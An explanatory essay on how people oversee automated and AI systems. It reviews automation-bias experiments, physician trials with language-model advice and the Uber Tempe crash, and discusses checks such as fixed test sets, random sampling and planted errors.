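Some AI tasks are much more like filling a tank. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a classifier (software that sorts things into categories) to mark metal parts as cracked or sound. The classifier normally misses 5 per cent of cracked parts, but a dirty lens raises this to 30 per cent. The operator can't tell from the screen that more cracks are being missed, because it shows "sound" for every cracked part the classifier misses.

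A written procedure could have the operator run 20 parts with known cracks past the camera at the start of each shift, and stop the line if the classifier misses four or more. If p is the proportion of cracks that the classifier misses, the chance of stopping the line is:

P(4 or more misses) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3.

The classifier has about a 2 per cent chance of failing the check with a clean lens and an 89 per cent chance with a dirty one. The operator doesn't need to know how the classifier works, and the fixed limit of four misses means they don't have to judge the result. The check is possible because the classifier has one narrow job and somebody already knows the right answer for each test part. It wouldn't show whether the classifier can detect a new kind of crack that none of the 20 parts has.

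When an AI agent writes code, automated tests serve as fixed checks on it. A failed test is usually a good reason to look for a fault, but a pass means only that the code did what those tests required. A reviewer who takes a pass to mean that the code is correct makes much the same mistake as an operator who takes a signal that a command was sent to mean that the equipment carried it out.

### Telling people to verify

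The obvious instruction for an overseer is to verify the output before acting on it. Psychologists tested this on older automated aids, with discouraging results. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students worked on a simplified flying task, either alone or in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. A computer aid announced these events and gave directions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions, for example by reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was normal.

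All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's directions, and others that they must. A third group also learned how to avoid two errors that people make with such aids: missing a problem because the aid does not report it, and following the aid when other instruments contradict it. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

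The students told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directions. Those told they must verify followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect. With about 32 crews in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected. Teaching students about the errors helped, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six. No instruction reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, and having a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article on two-person crews.

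These students could have checked every direction by glancing at the gauges or the map. People overseeing a language model rarely have such an easy check, so telling them to "verify the output" will probably help even less unless they are also told what to compare it with.

An imperfect aid can still reduce errors overall. In another experiment, Skitka gave the aid to half of 80 students. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and those without it to about 84. An employer that removed a fairly reliable aid to reduce automation bias could therefore see more errors.

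### Letting trainees see the system fail

Trainers can also let people experience a system's failures, which may make a stronger impression than a warning. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, a computer aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, so the researchers could record which ones they had looked at.

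Bahner and colleagues warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

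Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced such failures during training. The groups had only about ten people each, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The students who had only heard the warning had presumably learned from the first failure, but in a real spacecraft, overlooking that fault could have caused serious damage.

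However, the training did not make students more careful in general. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and about three-quarters of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

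In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) report a larger experiment on wrong diagnoses, with 88 students and a similar simulation. The students first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers told them always to cross-check the aid. Of the 44 who had never seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis, nine accepted the one it made at the end. Of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two did. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference.

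Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but questioning suggested that four of them had not properly taken the readings in. Bainbridge worried that operators who write down readings at intervals might also fail to take them in. An employer can use a signed checklist or a log of clicks to confirm that an overseer opened the evidence, but needs some other test to find out whether they understood it.

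Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These experiments support that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Training can still be useful, since 20 per cent of students accepted a wrong diagnosis when they had not seen an earlier failure, compared with 5 per cent when they had seen one. The benefit lasted at least until the end of a two-hour session, but an employer would need it to last for months.

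Deciding which failures to show trainees is harder for AI systems. A trainee who has caught a language model inventing references may start checking references but still trust its arithmetic. Trainers can reduce this problem by showing many kinds of error and updating the examples whenever the model changes. But the narrow learning in these experiments is a reason to doubt that trainees will be ready for failures nobody has discovered yet.

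### Telling people which way the system errs

A warning might work better if it described the system's errors more precisely. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults to look for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed, aided by software that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The software classified about 83 per cent of the images correctly throughout, but the researchers varied the balance between misses and false alarms.

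| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Mines missed in 50 images with a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 |

Everyone worked with both settings. Before each one, half the participants learned which setting was on and what rate of false alarms to expect.

The informed participants trusted the software more. They were about equally willing to report a mine at both settings, whereas the uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the software raised more alarms. But the information did not make participants better at telling a mine from a rock.

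An overseer can become more suspicious without becoming better at recognising errors. Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 AI scores, of which 10 are wrong. She catches five of the wrong ones and needlessly overrides eight of the 90 sound ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, she catches eight of the wrong scores but overrides 28 of the sound ones. Knocton and colleagues measured people's ability to tell the two apart with this formula:

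d′ = z(proportion of errors caught) − z(proportion of sound cases rejected)

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The recruiter's d′ is about 1.3 both before and after the warning, so the warning has only made her more willing to override. This may still be worthwhile if a wrong score does much more harm than a needless override. The drivers who used the digital tutor changed in a similar way.

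Greater trust is not necessarily an improvement either. Knocton and colleagues' participants judged 84 per cent of the images correctly in their second block without the software, and 81 to 82 per cent with it. At the high false-alarm setting, they were significantly worse at detecting mines than in that unaided block. The information therefore increased their trust in software that did not visibly help them.

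The researchers' script also shows how easy it is to misstate error rates. It gave the false alarm rate at the high setting as 24 per cent of trials, but the true rate was 24 per cent of trials without a mine, or 12 per cent of all trials. If the printed script lists the alternatives in the same order throughout, participants also heard that the software might detect fewer mines at the high setting, when it detected more.

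### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Experiments with language models now test people who have had much more preparation than a short warning. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

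Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other. About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the average drop on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

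The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might also have scored 73 per cent, or they might have scored 60.

The 14-point gap also overstates the harm from the errors. In the three altered cases, the comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Only a group without ChatGPT could separate the two. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested the effect of using a language model, but all 60 of its physicians had AI training too. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give everyone the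 same flawed advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether on-screen accuracy information helped physicians who had AI training. The 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers based these ratings on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

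The intervention was mainly a change of design, because the traffic light is a status indicator. The benchmark figure is closer to a written warning. The trial did not test the two separately, but the light probably had more effect, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't help people identify which cases are wrong.

The light also has to be accurate. The researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, so three other language models had a fair chance of detecting them. Language models may share some of their natural mistakes, and if all of them judged the same wrong diagnosis correct, the physician would see a green light beside it. A physician who had learned to rely on the light might check less carefully than one who had never had it. Training would need to explain what the light measures, just as operators need to know what the "inlet closed" light is based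 on.

### Instructions that do not have to name the error

A procedure for AI can give instructions for reviewing any output, whether or not anyone has predicted what will go wrong. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants likewise do not depend on predicting the fault.

One such instruction is to form an opinion before looking at the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians and laypeople who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. Physicians were especially likely to defer when they saw the language model's explanation first, so a persuasive explanation does not necessarily make an error easier to catch.

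A hospital could turn this into a one-line instruction, such as "Write down your own diagnosis before you open the AI's." The instruction applies to any wrong diagnosis, including new kinds. But the study compared orders of presentation and didn't test an instruction, and a busy physician may not follow a rule that takes away much of the time the AI saves. Software could enforce the rule by hiding the AI's diagnosis until the physician has written something.

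The rule is easier to follow for a diagnosis than for a long piece of work. A developer can't write their own 2,000 lines of code before reviewing an agent's, but they could write down beforehand what the finished program must do and which files the agent should leave alone, then compare the result with that list. The list gives the developer some of what a set point gives a plant operator, a standard to check against, but it includes only the requirements they think of.

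A procedure can also specify which outputs to check. The people who oversaw the AI grader in Faas and colleagues' workshops had a sample solution to compare answers with, but they had to choose their own approach. The approaches they tried included checking everything, looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, concentrating on borderline cases, and favouring tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An overseer who favours enjoyable tests may never see the answers that are hardest for the AI to grade.

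A simple alternative is to check 20 answers, chosen at random, for a minute each. If the AI has graded eight of the 82 answers wrongly, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − C(74, 20) / C(82, 20) ≈ 0.91

On average, the sample would include about two of the eight errors, so the other six students would still have the wrong grade. Random checks can therefore help the overseer decide whether to trust the grader, but they won't correct every grade. The procedure should state what happens after the overseer finds an error, for example that someone regrades the whole batch by hand. Training also matters, because the calculation assumes that the overseer recognises any wrong grade in the sample.

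### The Uber test car

Instructions and training depend on the overseer paying attention. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

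The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could dependably check the software by looking through the windscreen, unlike a physician who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Uber had trained its operators and had a rule against using phones while driving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for having no adequate way to counter complacency. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Without regular checks, an employer may not find out that operators are breaking a rule until someone gets hurt.

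Some months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. The NTSB thought that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but the second crew members there had multiplication problems to solve as well as instruments to watch. In a car, a colleague can at least see that the operator is looking at a phone.

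After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the cars and began to monitor operators in real time. It also stopped disabling the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself. These changes to staffing, supervision and engineering suited the failure, because another reminder about phones would probably not have prevented it.

The wider organisation also affects how people use military automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It lists training, processes and policies among the influences on automation bias, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. This kind of case study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of policies.

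People who review AI output all day may also stop paying attention, especially if the output is nearly always right. An employer can test for this by planting known errors among the real outputs, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures security staff check. The recruiter might see two planted wrong scores a week and learn immediately afterwards whether she caught them. She would keep seeing the AI fail, and the employer would learn how many errors she misses. Someone would have to remove every planted error before it affected an applicant. A good result would also apply only to the kinds of error the employer thought to plant.
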